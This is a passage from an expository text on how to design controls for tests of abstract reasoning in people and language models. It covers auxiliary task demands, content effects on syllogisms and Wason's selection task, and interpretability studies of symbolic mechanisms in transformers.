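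## What else could explain a pass or a failure?

Repeating a question can separate a model's random slips from its sensitivity to wording. Other explanations of a score need their own controls, which designers have to plan before the test because the score will look the same whichever explanation is right.

### When a system passes

The items may contain a clue that the designer missed. One control is to remove the part that is supposed to matter and see whether the system still passes. Musker and colleagues did this with their word-and-symbol puzzles. In one puzzle, "square" goes with three capital Cs, "rectangle" with three small ones and "circle" with two capitals, and the solver has to find the symbols for "oval". The solver is meant to notice that an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square, which gives two small Cs. But the symbols alone suggest the same answer, so the researchers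 included a version without words.

Another version used unrelated words, such as "banana" and "fireplace". A solver that does worse with these than with no words is probably trying to use the words, although ignoring them would be easier. In a third version, "torso" goes with V, "shirt" with V#V and "head" with M, among other lines, and the solver must say what goes with "hat". Four answers fit the symbols about equally well, so a solver that ignores the words should be right only 25% of the time.

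A system may also pass by using content it already knew. Respelling a puzzle, as Khouja and colleagues did, tests for this better than writing a new one, because researchers can compare scores on the same puzzle with and without the familiar content.

A system that passes a test with new content may still have learned the relation for only one kind of material. New objects of the same kind cannot reveal this, as shown by the networks that recognised sameness in some outlines but not others. The control is to change the kind of material. By Hummel and Heaton's demanding standard, a system should represent "larger than" in the same way for a lion and a monkey as for $2,000 and $1,000. A designer who tests size with animals could therefore repeat the test with prices.

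### When a system fails

A system may understand the relation but be unable to carry out one of the steps. Before setting any analogies in a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w, a researcher can ask the system which letter comes after k. If it cannot answer "w", its failure on the analogies doesn't show whether it understands analogy.

A good score on the single step does not completely rule out this explanation. If a system finds the next letter 95% of the time and an analogy takes four such steps, it will get all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), even if it understands the analogy perfectly. Single-step errors could therefore fully explain a score near 80%, but not one of 40%.

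Musker and colleagues call such obstacles auxiliary task demands. Several others have fairly simple controls:

- **Unfamiliar formatting.** Keep the familiar content and change only the layout. If the score falls anyway, the layout is at least part of the problem, as it was when Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap in their number grids.
- **Tokens.** An invented name may reach a language model as several chunks of text, while an ordinary word arrives as one. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this by drawing their symbols at random from the model's own list of tokens.
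- **Memory load.** Keep the relation and vary how much the system has to hold in mind, or let it keep notes. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games once the software preserved its earlier reasoning.
- **A misunderstood instruction.** Start with easy items in the same format, or show worked examples. Musker and colleagues gave their questions in groups of four and revealed the answers to the earlier ones.

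Worked examples can teach the relation that the test is meant to measure. Kroupin and Carey gave four-year-olds practice games that avoided this by using number or size instead of sameness.

### Believable and unbelievable content

The meaning of the words can also affect the score. A content effect is a difference in reasoning performance between problems with the same logical form but different subject matter. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people with five language models on three tasks. It used newly written items because the classic ones are online and may have been in the models' training data.

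The easiest task was a one-step inference. "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are" should end with "smaller than seas". If the sentence begins "If seas are smaller than puddles", the valid conclusion is that puddles are bigger than seas, which is false. A third version used invented words, such as "vuffs" and "feps". People and models did well on all three versions, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy. But the models were less confident when the conclusion contradicted ordinary beliefs.

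The second task was to judge whether syllogisms are valid. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are. In one example, the premises are that every student reads and that some readers write essays, and the conclusion is that some students write essays.

The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not be students. People are much less likely to accept the same argument when "write essays" becomes "are professors". In the experiment, people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Both tended to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed. When the conclusion was unbelievable, answers from people and most models depended more on the logic.

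The third was the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose the two cards you must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3, although nothing behind the 3 could break the rule.

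Lampinen and colleagues used realistic rules (skydivers must have a parachute), arbitrary ones (cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion) and nonsense ones. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. All five models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of them.

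The large models generally did better than people on this task and made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often chose a card like F, to which the rule does not apply.

The longer preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), describes a test of whether the realistic rules were easier only because it is easier to see that a surgeon is a doctor than that "crises" is a plural. The researchers asked one of the models, Chinchilla, which of two cards better matched each half of a rule. It did about equally well on every kind of rule, so ease of matching cannot explain why the realistic rules were easier.

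They also joined halves of different realistic rules, such as "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". The models still scored well above chance on these, but close to chance on rules that contradicted expectations, such as one requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit. Familiar parts therefore helped even when the rule made no sense, as long as the rule did not conflict with what the model had learned.

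People's accuracy also falls when a test replaces familiar content with something strange. To conclude from a fall in a model's accuracy that it reasons less abstractly than people do, a researcher therefore also needs people's scores on the same items.

### Do newer models still show the effect?

The published study also tested several Gemini models, with similar results. Asking a strong model to write out its reasoning could raise its accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules to a fairly high level.

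Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this change on a set of 1,280 syllogisms. These are the test results for Qwen3-14B, an open model:

| Argument | Answering directly | Reasoning in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 90.8% | 99.1% |
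| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The content effect is the average of two gaps in scores, one between the two kinds of valid argument and one between the two kinds of invalid argument. It was 21 percentage points for direct answers and less than 2 with written reasoning. A habit of answering "invalid" cannot produce such a gap, because it lowers the scores on both kinds of valid argument equally.

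Without this precaution, an answering habit can look like a content effect. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Accuracy averaged 10.8 points higher when belief and logic agreed. But they counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the invalid arguments had unbelievable conclusions and only 20 had believable ones. A model that ignored belief and called every argument invalid would therefore be right on 78% of the items where belief and logic agree and 26% of those where they conflict, a gap of 52 points.

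Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, at 47 points, but it recognised only 16% of the valid arguments, so most of its gap could come from this habit. The best models had almost no gap; Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 100% when belief and logic agreed and 98.6% when they conflicted. Such high scores may also mean that the syllogisms were too easy to reveal an effect, as the sentences about seas and puddles were.

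### Looking inside a model

Two systems can get the same score in different ways. Researchers can sometimes tell these ways apart by altering a network's internal activity and seeing how its answers change.

Yang and colleagues did this with Llama3-70B and the ABA and ABB patterns used with infants. The model received two complete examples made of random words and the start of a third, and it completed the third correctly 95% of the time. The researchers proposed that it does this in three steps, each carried out by different attention heads:

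1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the items in an example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these marks to predict whether the missing item is an A or a B.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has that role in the unfinished example.

To test this, they used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. For instance, "ga ti ga" and "ti ga ga" both end in "ga", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the activity of certain heads from one prompt to the other moved the model's answer towards the one the other rule would give. The last word in each example was the same in both prompts, so those heads must have carried information about its role.

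Disabling the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead disabled the heads with the weakest effects in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same result. This is good evidence that the model uses roles in this task, though it covers only one model and one simple relation. The first two groups of heads also kept some information about the particular words, which Yang and colleagues suggest could explain some content effects.

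Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether adding a clue to the training data would prevent such a mechanism from forming. They trained small transformers on the same two patterns. In one version of the data, any symbol could be an A or a B. In the most biased version, half the symbols appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a model could learn each symbol's role without comparing anything. All the models scored close to 100% on ordinary test items.

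The researchers then changed the model's activity at the last item of the example, subtracting the average pattern for that item's role and adding the average pattern for the other role. If a model relies on roles, its answer should switch to the one the opposite rule gives. This happened in 98% of trials when training contained no clue, and in almost none when the clue was complete. This difference did not show in the ordinary test scores.

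Swapping the symbols' roles at test exposed the problem in models trained with the complete clue and 100 symbols, which failed, but models trained with the clue and a larger vocabulary passed. If the intervention also has no effect in the larger-vocabulary models, they must be passing by some means it does not detect. An intervention that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that works.

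Variety in the training data again made a large difference. With 100 symbols, the intervention switched 5% of answers when there were two patterns and 95% when there were ten. Networks without attention also reached 100% when trained on 10,000 symbols, so the mechanism does not depend on the design of transformers.

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of content effects inside models. They compared a model's average activity for arguments it called valid and arguments it called invalid, then did the same for single statements it called true or false. The two differences were fairly similar, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Adding the true-false difference to a model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid. Across ten models, those whose two differences were more similar tended to have larger content effects.

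This similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because it stayed high when the models reasoned in writing and the content effect almost disappeared. A related 2025 study by Kim, Valentino and Freitas found reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content but are entangled with world knowledge, according to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper on a competition entry for judging syllogisms.

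### Should a test exclude useful clues?

If content usually helps reasoning, a test that removes it may seem to measure something of little practical use. Lampinen and colleagues observe that people who doubt that language models reason often assume that reasoning works on symbols without meaning. But people also draw on their beliefs when they reason, and this usually leads them to the right conclusion faster because most situations they encounter are familiar. A language model may benefit in the same way, since most of the text it has to predict is believable. Schwartz and Stanovsky make a similar objection to balanced training data.

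Poddar and colleagues raise a different doubt about perfect logic. A model whose reasoning is unaffected by belief may be good at logic, but it is a poor model of how people think.

Hummel and Heaton regard inferences that hold whatever the objects are, like their example with x, y and z, as the basis of logic, mathematics and science. If the objects' features also give away the answer, a correct answer does not show that the system made the inference. This is a reason to exclude those features from a test, even if they are normally available.

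I think both sides are right about different uses of a score. A test meant to predict how well a system will do everyday work should include the clues found in that work. But someone who wants an argument checked needs a system that can reject "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers", even though the conclusion is true. Lampinen and colleagues serve both purposes by reporting separate scores for content that supports the logic, conflicts with it, or is meaningless.

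A system can also handle translation and inference separately. In the UFAL-CUNI entry, one component translates each sentence into a logical formula, and a conventional theorem prover then checks whether the conclusion follows. The prover doesn't use the meanings of the words, but beliefs about a sentence's subject, such as roses, could still distort the translation.
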